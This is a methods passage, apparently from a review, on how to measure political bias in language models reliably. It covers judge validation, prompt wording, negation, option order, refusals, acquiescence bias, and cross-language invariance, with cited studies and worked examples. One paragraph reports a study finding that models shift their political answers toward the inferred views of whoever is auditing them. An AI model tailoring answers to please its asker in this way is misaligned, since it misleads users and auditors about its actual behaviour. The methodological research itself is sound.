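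Human ratings show whether the judge measures what the researcher intended. In the same study, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. On the half chosen at random, their agreement with each other was 0.81 (weighted kappa), and Claude's agreement with them was 0.69. On the half where Claude and GLM had disagreed most, Claude's agreement with them fell to 0.24, so a random sample alone would have overstated Claude's reliability on such pairs.

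The human-rated samples used to check model judges are often small. In Martorell and colleagues' study, the DeepSeek judge matched the human majority on 88% of 60 replies, but with so few replies the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 94%. A reasonable minimum would be a few hundred texts, half chosen at random and half chosen because the judges disagreed about them. Human raters have national perspectives too, so for texts about Taiwan or Ukraine, a researcher should recruit raters from each side and report their scores separately.

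## Checking wording, answer order and refusals

Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge, but a model's choice can depend on how the researcher words the question, orders the options or insists on an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected that forced-choice results change with the prompt. They found twelve studies that gave language models the Political Compass, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve pushed the models to pick an option, and none conclusively showed that its results would hold if the wording changed. A researcher can test for such problems by changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

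### Rewording the question

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten opening lines with the same meaning, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". They tested these lines on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that had complied most often when forced to choose. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. Across the ten openings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

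Later checks found more stable answers.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues | Sakhawat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Opening line (10 versions) | Instruction to answer as a voter (3 rewordings) | Opening line (10 versions, based on Röttger and colleagues) |
| Models | 2 | 33 | 7 |
| Questions | 62 statements | 92 survey items | 178 statements from three questionnaires |
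| Result | Contradictions on 14 and 23 statements | Average kappa of about 0.7 with the original wording | Over 90% of variance from the model, under 2% from the wording |

If a model supports half the policies and opposes half, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of its answers stay the same when the wording changes, so about 14 of the 92 change. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, but 14 changes to the right would move a model's score considerably. Kappa doesn't measure the direction of changes, so it could be the same if the changes cancelled out and left the score where it was.

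The third column comes from *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which ran each questionnaire once per model and wording. The authority scale of the SapplyValues questionnaire was an exception to the 90%, with model identity explaining only 73% of the variance. These shares also depend on which models are in the sample, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the only one on the economic right. Recalculating from the published averages without Grok lowers the share explained by model identity on the Political Compass economic axis only from about 99% to 96%, so the result doesn't depend on Grok.

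Since the opening lines were nearly the same, most of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues probably comes from the models tested. The economic scores of the seven newer models had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points across the ten openings, small enough to distinguish Grok from Gemini, but not Llama 4 Maverick (−4.0) from Qwen (−4.1). Larger changes to the prompt can still change the results. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that phrasing significantly influenced scores. Changes of tone also moved some of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

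Neither Aldahoul and colleagues nor Sakhawat and colleagues reworded the policy statements. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the original wording because a reworded questionnaire would need to be validated again. Their results therefore show that answers are stable when the instruction changes, but not whether they are stable when the statements are reworded.

### Negating the statement

A model that supports a rent cap should agree with "Rents should be capped" and disagree with "Rents should not be capped". If it agrees with both versions on most topics, it tends to agree regardless of what the statement says. Disagreeing with both on most topics shows the opposite tendency. If it agrees with both on some topics and disagrees with both on others, its answers probably don't depend on the word "not".

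*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models with human survey respondents, found signs that models can misread negated statements. People's average answers to positively worded and reversed statements differed by 2.00 points. Every model had a smaller gap, and one had a gap of only 0.21 points because it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Its answers to the positive statements alone would not have revealed the problem.

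Negating a test's statements can also change a model's political score. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left but scored much closer to the center on a negated version of the Political Compass. A partial tendency to agree with any statement could produce this pattern, because it would raise the left-wing score in one version and lower it in the other.

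A model can keep its stance when a question is reworded in the same direction but change it when the question is reversed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether proposed actions were wise. Under each of five rewordings in the same direction, at least 15 of the models remained reluctant to endorse the actions. The researchers then asked whether the actions were unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B kept their stance, answering yes to 75–90% of these questions after calling only 19–36% of the actions wise. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, all Chinese, reversed theirs under all three reversed wordings, so their apparent caution had been a preference for the word "No". The questions weren't political, but in a similar study of policy with every question asked in one direction, researchers could easily mistake an answering habit for a national difference.

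### Reversing the answer options

Some models choose an option because of its position. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the base version of Mistral Nemo from one comparison because it supported every policy when "Support" came first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" came first. If a researcher tests only one order, this habit can look like consistent support or opposition. Averaging over both orders makes the model look like a perfect centrist, and even a weaker habit pulls the score towards the middle, as random votes do. Researchers should therefore report the share of answers that changed with the order as well as the average score.

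The letter in front of an option can matter more than its position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing the letters reduced a measure of how unevenly GPT-3.5 used the options from 5.5 to 1.0. The reversed version of a question should therefore change "A. Support, B. Oppose" to "A. Oppose, B. Support". Writing "B. Oppose, A. Support" would keep each letter with its old answer, so the test would miss a preference for the letter A.

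Models may also treat the ends of a numerical scale differently from people. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared simulated political groups with real ones. Adding verbal labels to the ends of the scale moved the divide between the simulated groups closer to the human pattern in all six comparisons. Models and people should therefore get the same labels.

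### Changing the role and the asker

Aldahoul and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend to be a voter from their survey questions. The models' answers still largely matched the original ones (kappa of about 0.7), so the role alone doesn't explain the political pattern. When asked to answer "as an LLM", several models stopped taking positions, but kappa stayed above 0.6 among those that still answered most questions.

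These averages cover 33 of the 43 models because the researchers left out any model that took a position on fewer than half the items under at least one version of the prompt. The omitted models include those whose behaviour changed most, so the averages overstate how stable the full group was.

A prompt can also suggest who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, varying only the asker's stated identity, and concludes that political tests partly measure how models adapt their answers to suit the asker. The sign of this problem is that answers shift towards the asker's presumed politics while the questions stay the same. Sakhawat and colleagues told every model that it was answering a survey for academic research. They never varied that sentence, so their check could not detect any effect it had.

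Changing the role may affect a model's score more than its rank. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and varied the role, the topic and other features. The models stayed in broadly the same order even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is to the left of another than that either is left of centre, provided that the order doesn't come from stable answering habits.

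### Lifting the forced choice

Röttger and colleagues also gave ten models the four Political Compass options without requiring them to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave one for 75.8% of the statements. Adding "or I will lose my job" to a forced-choice prompt made some models answer more often and others less, while the two GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any version. A chart of forced answers can therefore show a position for a model that would normally decline to take one.

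They then asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still take a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the free answers as more right-leaning and libertarian. The one-way pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that the models agreed more readily in multiple choice or disagreed more readily in essays. The political direction of the shift would then depend on which statements they had agreed with in multiple choice. Researchers could test this by negating the statements in both formats. A real move to the right would both increase agreement with right-wing statements and reduce agreement with left-wing ones.

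### Repeating the draw

When a researcher sends the same prompt again, any change in the answer comes from chance or from a change to the system. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, asked each question five times at the models' default settings and calculated

reliability = 1 − (average difference between pairs of answers) / 2

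with answers scored from −1 to 1. If a model strongly agrees three times and strongly disagrees twice, six of the ten pairs differ by 2 points, so the average difference is 1.2 and the reliability is 0.4. The ten models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 with direct questions. Most scored lower when told to reason before answering.

Repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative wording. If a researcher uses *W* versions of a question and repeats each one *R* times, the variance of the average is roughly

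σ²(wording) / *W* + σ²(chance) / (*W* × *R*)

It is better to collect the thirty answers per question recommended earlier from different versions of the question than from thirty identical prompts. If the standard deviation were 0.2 between wordings and 0.6 between repeats, thirty repeats of one wording would leave a standard error of about 0.23. Five wordings in two answer orders, with three repeats of each, would also give thirty answers but reduce the error to about 0.13, provided all ten versions vary independently. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

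### Why stable answers can still be invalid

A model can give the same answer to a question every time without having a coherent position on the topic. In Kour and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest reliability, 0.99, but the least consistent answers to different questions on the same topic. The standard deviation of its answers within a topic averaged 0.64. This average could not exceed 0.5 if the answers on each topic were all on one side of neutral, so the model firmly took both sides on at least some topics.

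Stable answering habits also make a questionnaire look reliable. A model that always agrees gets the same score with every paraphrase, and the variance analysis that Sakhawat and colleagues used would attribute that score to model identity. The 90% therefore shows that something about the models is stable, but this could be their political stance, their answering habits or both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two for personality and attitudes to risk. They gave 56 models 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, none of them political. Their formula for an answer is

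answer = *m* + *k* × (θ − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait and *b* the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers. The sign *k* is 1 for a forward item, such as "I worry about things" in a test of neuroticism, and −1 for a reversed one, such as "I keep my cool". Let *F* and *R* be the respondent's average answers to the forward and reversed items. Then

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

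*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

The same method works for politics. Suppose a model's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, averages 4.4 with left-wing statements and 3.2 with right-wing ones. Its stance is 0.6 points left of the midpoint, and its bias towards agreeing is 0.8 points. A questionnaire with only left-wing statements would place it 1.4 points left of the midpoint, while one with only right-wing statements would place it 0.2 points to the right.

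On the five personality scales, people who gave high answers to forward items tended to give low answers to reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people. Models that gave high answers to forward items tended to give high answers to reversed ones too, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81. If ρ is the correlation, bias toward high or low answers accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the differences between respondents, which is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

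Meyer and colleagues found that the correlations stayed positive when they removed the five models that gave the same number to every item, and also when they removed the reversed items that contained a negation. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

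Internal consistency, a common check on questionnaires, doesn't detect this bias and can even increase because of it. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to the items correlate, was 0.85 to 0.96 for the models when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but fell below zero on balanced questionnaires. A high alpha on a political questionnaire where most left-wing answers are "agree" is therefore weak evidence of a political position.

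The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so it is most relevant to rankings and comparisons of national averages. If every model had the same left-wing stance, bias could explain nearly all the differences between them even though the shared stance was real. The models Meyer and colleagues tested clustered near the middle of each trait, but models may not do so on political questions. Someone would need to repeat the analysis with balanced political statements before citing the figure as the share of bias in political tests.

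Even an unbiased and reliable score may not predict behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models 30 times about habits such as refusing ambiguous requests. The resulting scales were reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' actual replies was 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below the average model on guardedness, but human raters found it much more guarded than average.

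Sakhawat and colleagues ran a political version of this test by having 26 models rate the slant of 1,063 news articles. The models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. With only 26 models, however, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Scale names can also mislead. Across models, the social axis of the Political Compass had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority scale (0.03) but a strong one with the SapplyValues measure of cultural progressivism (about 0.7). A "libertarian" score on the Political Compass may therefore be a poor guide to a model's attitude to authority.

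### Counting refusals

Before choosing a statistical treatment, a researcher should separate real refusals from other answers that don't fit the format. Röttger and colleagues read 100 answers that didn't fit. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion, but it still argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22. Only 6 were outright refusals. Discarding all 100 would have lost the 22 answers with a political direction.

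Researchers can treat refusals as missing data. They can drop only the answers that a model refused, which means that different models are scored on different questions, or drop a question for every model if any model refused it. The second rule is fairer but can discard much of the data. It would have removed 71% of the combinations of topic and language in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues. Refusals can also distort measures of stability. Nguyen and Ahmad mark the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because a score of zero would make constant refusal look like perfect consistency.

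Researchers can instead count a refusal as a neutral answer. Kour and colleagues do this when they measure how strongly a model takes sides. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the rest with full conviction therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that mildly agrees with everything. Their reliability measure separates refusal from neutrality, because switching between the two is a change in behaviour. Offering a middle option doesn't solve the problem. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that people use middle options for several reasons, and that choosing "maybe" differs from declining to answer.

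Suppose a model gets 50 questions, answers 24 to the left and 8 to the right, and refuses 18.

| Treatment of the 18 refusals | Left share |
|---|---|
| Missing | 24/32 = 75% |
| Neutral, counted as half left and half right | 33/50 = 66% |
| All would have been right-wing answers | 24/50 = 48% |
| All would have been left-wing answers | 42/50 = 84% |

The last two rows are bounds on the left share. Without assumptions about the refused questions, we can conclude only that it lies between 48% and 84%. The gap between the bounds equals the refusal rate, here 36 percentage points, and asking the same questions again won't narrow it if the model keeps refusing them.

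A second model might answer all 50 questions and give 30 left-wing answers, or 60%. The first model seems further left at 75%, but 60% lies within its bounds. If 25 of the second model's left-wing answers were to the 32 questions both models answered, its left-wing share on those questions is 78%, slightly higher than the first model's. The apparent difference came from the 18 questions the first model avoided. This can easily distort comparisons between countries, because some Chinese and Russian models refuse far more often on sensitive subjects.

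Refusal can also be an outcome to measure. A model that criticises one government on request but declines to criticise another has treated them differently, even if it never states an opinion about either. Studies should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the stance score, and break refusals down by topic and by the side that an answer would favour.

### Estimating refusal and stance separately

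Wachter and colleagues use two item response models in sequence, one for whether a model answers and one for what it answers. The first has the same form as the model for votes, with *r* for a model's readiness to refuse, β for the question's cutpoint and α for its discrimination:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*r* − β)))

The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where the standard model has a plus, which would make some probabilities negative.

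The second stage uses only the questions that the model answered, on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. It is a generalised partial credit model, which compares neighbouring answers. With the answers arranged from left to right, the probability of the answer further right, given that the model chose one of two neighbours, is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *c*)))

where *x* is the model's stance and each pair of neighbours has its own cutpoint *c*. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can therefore be larger on one question than on another. The stage also takes into account which questions a model answered. Left-wing answers to questions on which nearly everyone answers left move *x* less than left-wing answers to divisive ones.

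Wachter and colleagues tested the method on three versions each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B: the original, one they had trained to be liberal and one they had trained to be conservative. They collected 105 open-ended answers per prompt from each version, using 105 prompts, and another model sorted the answers into the four categories or "prefer not to answer". The original models often avoided the question. The 630 answers per prompt come from only six versions of two models, so the estimated properties of the questions may not hold for the models of late 2026.

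Separating the stages doesn't recover the missing answers. The second stage assumes that, for a given *x* and question, whether a model refuses is unrelated to the answer it would have given. If a model refuses exactly when it would otherwise have answered to the right, its estimate will still be too far left, with a small standard error if there are many answers. The bounds don't need this assumption, so a researcher should report them alongside the estimate of *x*.

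## Checking whether the scale means the same across languages and respondents

A model can get different scores in English and Spanish even if its stance is the same in both. The Spanish statements may be harsher or milder than the English ones, or measure something slightly different. The same problem arises when researchers give a language model a questionnaire written for people.

### Measurement invariance

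Scores are comparable between groups only if the questionnaire works in the same way for each of them, a property called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

*F*(*X* | θ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | θ)

Here *X* stands for the answers, θ for a respondent's position on the hidden trait, *g* for the group and *F* for the distribution of the answers. The groups can be languages, countries, or people and models. Their average positions may differ, but respondents with the same position must have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group.

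Researchers usually test this with a simple equation for each question *j*:

answer(*j*) = α(*j*) + λ(*j*) × θ + noise

The loading λ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait, like the discrimination of a bill. The intercept α is the typical answer of a respondent at θ = 0, so harsher wording that fewer people accept lowers the intercept. Stronger forms of invariance require more of the equation to be the same in every group.

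| Form | What is the same in every group | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | The broad structure of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average positions |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | The spread and reliability of the scores |

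To find out which form holds, researchers add these constraints one at a time and check how well the equation still fits. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this for men and women simulated by a language model. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell from 0.954 to 0.953 when the loadings had to be equal, and to 0.932 when the intercepts also had to be equal. By a common rule of thumb, a fall of more than 0.01 is too large, so the average scores of the simulated men and women cannot safely be compared.

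### One bad translation

Item bias occurs when a single question doesn't measure the same thing across languages or respondents. Suppose a questionnaire given to models in English and Spanish includes the statement "The country needs a more liberal government" and scores agreement as left-wing. Most Americans would read the statement that way, but in Spanish "liberal" usually means in favour of free markets, so a model that agrees in Spanish could be scored as left-wing even though it is endorsing free markets.

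| Statement | Model A, English | Model B, English | Model A, Spanish | Model B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax high incomes more | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Raise unemployment benefit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cap rents | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A more liberal government | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Average | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Average without the last statement | −1.00 | −0.67 | −1.00 | −0.67 |

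Model A scores further left than model B in English, but B scores further left in Spanish. Neither model's politics have changed. Model A's answers strongly support a left-wing government and strongly oppose a free-market one, which is consistent. When the scale's last statement is left out, A scores further left in both languages.

The models' order changed because the statement's loading changed sign. If the translation had only been harsher, and had lowered both models' agreement by the same amount, both averages would have shifted equally. We couldn't have compared the Spanish scores with the English ones, but the order within each language would still have been right.

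Loadings seem to change more in translation than intercepts do. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to about 100 language models' answers to maths questions in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for a question's difficulty but only 0.1 for its discrimination. Difficulty was more stable for science and medicine than for subjects such as business and the humanities. Political statements may well be even less stable, because they depend more on connotation than science questions do.

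### Scales validated on people

Even in one language, a scale that works for people may not work for models. Sühr and colleagues compared how 470 people and 100 runs of GPT-4 responded to a personality-test statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explains 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explains about 6%.

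All 100 runs came from the same model, however, so the differences between them are mostly chance, and any trait is unlikely to explain much of them. A better test uses many models as respondents. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claims inner experiences, and partly how far it gives socially desirable answers. A model's developer doesn't determine its score on this component, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, both from OpenAI, were far apart.

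Most political questions aren't about inner experience, so this component may matter less for them. But happiness and national pride are two of the ten indicators used for the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model that declines to claim feelings could get a different position on the map from one that answers as if it had them, even if both give the same answers to every policy question.

The answering habits that Meyer and colleagues found with reversed statements also violate invariance, because those statements can't have the same loadings for models as for people.

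Comparing a model's average position with a national public's requires scalar invariance between models and people. Comparing models with each other requires it only among models, but Sühr and colleagues argue that invariance among models can't be assumed either, because developers fine-tune their models on different data. A formal test would need many independent models from each country, and there are too few labs to provide them.

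Exact invariance may also be too strict a standard. Didenko and colleagues note that some researchers consider it excessive, and that scales used to survey people also fail the scalar test across populations. It is more useful to ask whether the failures are large enough to change the conclusion. One way to find out is to change the language and see whether the models still rank in the same order.

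### Five models in three languages

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Eduardo Levy Yeyati and two colleagues, compared five models' answers to the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. Each model answered each of the 62 statements four times, in separate conversations. Lower scores mean further left or more libertarian.

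| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

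Every model is on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 social scores are libertarian. The order of the models is much less stable. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, between four and five reverse when the language changes from English to Spanish or French. A random order would reverse five on average, so the English ranking is of very little use for predicting the Spanish or French one.

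The reversals are not independent, though. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which moves from furthest right in English to furthest left in Spanish. Some pairs were also nearly tied in English. The three GPT models are within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis, so their order there is not meaningful.

The official translations are not the main cause. The researchers used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English original, and three or four of the ten pairs on each axis reversed under both the official and the DeepL translations. They also checked all 62 official Spanish statements for changes in meaning. Removing the ten suspect statements didn't change the direction of any of the larger shifts.

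Wording within a language matters about as much as the language itself. When the researchers reworded the English questionnaire by translating it into German and back, four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics. The average shift between English and Spanish, ignoring direction, was only 0.8 points. When the questionnaires in both languages were reworded, GPT-3.5 no longer moved right in Spanish, and the other four models all moved left. Translating back and forth may have changed the meaning of some statements, and the researchers ran the reworded versions in separate sessions. Even so, researchers who use only one wording in each language can't tell how much of a shift comes from the language.

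A second questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, also gave different results in different languages, but the differences didn't match those on the first questionnaire. Only Mistral Large was clearly further left on economics in Spanish than in English on both tests. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore conclude that a score is specific to the language and questionnaire used, and they don't claim that a model has different politics in each language.

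### Sixteen languages and fourteen topics

Instead of using a questionnaire, Amayuelas and colleagues measure where a model's neutral passages fall between its own passages for and against a position. They found that language had a large effect on the scores, and that nearly all of this effect depended on the topic. The same language may shift scores towards one side on immigration and the other on healthcare, so applying one correction per language would not make the scores comparable.

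The pattern is similar across models. The average pattern of ten models correlates at 0.61 with the eleventh model's, or about 0.9 after correction for chance variation. This could mean that the languages themselves carry certain views, but all 11 models also received the same translated phrases, so a translation mistake would affect every model in the same way. An automated check found a possible problem with the direction of 29 of the 225 translated words for "supporting", "critical of" and similar terms.

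The study gives a rough idea of how much translation could matter. Replacing one of these words with a near-synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Differences in translation could therefore plausibly explain a good part of the language effect, but they would have to go beyond synonym choice to explain all of it. The pattern across languages also didn't correlate significantly with national values on any of the 11 topics that the researchers could match with World Values Survey questions, though 16 languages are too few to detect a weak correlation.

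These figures don't show that language affects what users read more than the developer does. The model writes new passages for and against each topic in each language, and its neutral passages are compared with those. If a model were warmer towards immigration in everything it wrote, its neutral passages could therefore still fall midway between the other two sets. Also, none of the 14 topics concerns a particular government, the subject on which we would most expect American and Chinese models to differ.

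### English and Chinese on American and Chinese issues

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these with 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Each of four models received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the replies on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

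The table shows the percentage of replies on the positive side minus the percentage on the negative side, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Origin | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
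| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | China | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On Chinese issues, every model is much more positive in Chinese. On American issues, the effect of the language depends on the developer: in Chinese, the American models become more positive and the Chinese models more negative. (A positive reply isn't always a pro-American one here, because this set includes issues such as cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.)

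Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and a model's country of origin using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of replies have the same mix of stances. The divergence averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between the two countries' models. Language has the stronger effect overall, especially on Chinese issues, but origin matters more on many American ones. The difference between the averages is statistically significant across issues, but it could easily change with other models because the study used only two per country. For refusals, Pan and Xu find that origin matters more than language.

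Part of the language effect may be item bias. Two of the issues on which several models differed most between languages were "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" and "Xi Jinping's approach to governance". The first suggests covert interference much more clearly in English than in the Chinese translation. The Chinese version of the second uses a respectful, classical phrase for the art of governing a country. A model might write more warmly in Chinese simply because the request sounds warmer. The study used one translation of each issue, so its results can't separate the effect of wording from a real difference in how models discuss China in each language.

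On Chinese issues, the average gap between the Chinese and American models is about 9 points in English but 24 in Chinese. A researcher who tested only in English would therefore find much weaker support for the creator claim.

### Why another study found few differences

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on the 239 voting advice statements from Ceron and colleagues' work. Overall, the models' answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

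They then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to agree with left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' positions moved by similar amounts in all five languages. This is good evidence that political training in English carries over to other European languages, at least in small models.

It might seem that European languages are simply too alike to show a difference, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues' three languages are among these five. Several differences in design are more likely explanations:

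- **Wordings:** Weeber and colleagues averaged each statement over 72 combinations of wording and instruction, with 30 answers to each. Much of the variation that a single wording would have produced cancels out.
- **Models:** They tested 15 models and kept the six that passed at least half of their robustness checks. The models that changed their answers most with the wording, and so perhaps with the language, were no longer in the comparison.
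- **Direction:** Their main regression looks for a shift that the models share. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results, the five economic shifts from English to Spanish average only 0.05 points, because GPT-3.5 moved right and Mistral Large moved left.
- **Topics:** The overall score combines eight policy areas. If a language shifts answers left on one topic and right on another, as the neutral-point study suggests, the combined score changes little.
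- **Statistical test:** For individual models, they used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the answers in each language as a separate sample. It ignores the fact that the statements were the same in every language, so it can miss small but regular shifts.

The two findings are compatible, because individual models' positions can shift enough to change their order even though Spanish may have no general effect on models' politics. Neither study tested attitudes to a particular state, for which Lim and Röttger found large differences between English and Chinese.

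### Testing and reporting by language

A comparison between countries should use at least two languages, with two independent translations of each statement and a reworded version of the original. If rewording the English statements changes the models' answers as much as switching to Chinese does, the study has not shown that language affects the answers.

The next step is to look for biased items. With enough models, a researcher can give each statement *j* its own shift δ in each language *l*:

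P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*j*) × (*x*(*m*, *l*) − *c*(*j*) − δ(*j*, *l*))))

where *x*(*m*, *l*) is the position of model *m* in that language. A statement with a large δ is harder or easier to agree with in translation than the model's other answers would suggest. The researcher can leave δ in the equation, which keeps the statement's information, or drop the statement. If this changes the ranking, both versions belong in the report.

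The equation needs some anchor statements with δ fixed at 0. Otherwise, adding 1 to every Spanish position and to every Spanish δ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and we couldn't tell whether the models were further right in Spanish or all the Spanish statements were worded differently. For anchors, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of their questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Official multilingual texts are another good source, such as the Swiss referendum booklets, which Barmettler used in four languages. The problem remains if all the anchors share a bias, but that bias shifts every model equally, so ranking models within a language is safer than comparing scores between languages.

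This version of the equation would miss the "liberal" statement because it allows the cutpoint to change but not the discrimination. A simple check is to correlate each statement with the rest of the scale, across models, in each language. If the correlation is clearly positive in English and negative in Spanish, the statement probably means something different in the two languages. With only a handful of models, this correlation is too noisy to rely on, and asking two bilingual readers whether the statement means the same in both languages will be more useful than a statistical check.

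Researchers should report a separate ranking for each language and treat models as tied when repeated runs or rewordings can change their order. A single score pooled over languages would hide differences between the rankings. On Levy Yeyati and colleagues' economic axis, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 is the furthest left of the five models in English, second in Spanish and fourth in French. Averaging the scores across the three languages would put GPT-5.2 furthest left, although it is furthest left only in French.

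## Separating the effects of training data and post-training

When a Chinese model and an American one give different political answers, the cause may be their pre-training data, their post-training, or both. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Both have the same pre-training, so any real difference comes from post-training. Researchers can also train a model further on text they have chosen and compare it with a copy without that training.

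### Base models and their post-trained versions

Aldahoul and colleagues made the first comparison using the American survey questions from their study of models and voters. They asked both versions of three models each question ten times, five with "Support" first and five with "Oppose" first. They placed each version's most common answers on their voter scale, where the average strong Democrat is at about −3.

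| Model | Origin | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | United Arab Emirates | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models mostly scored within about a point of Americans who identify with neither party. The exception was Llama's base model, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. After post-training, all three models scored near −2.75 on the same questions, close to the average strong Democrat.

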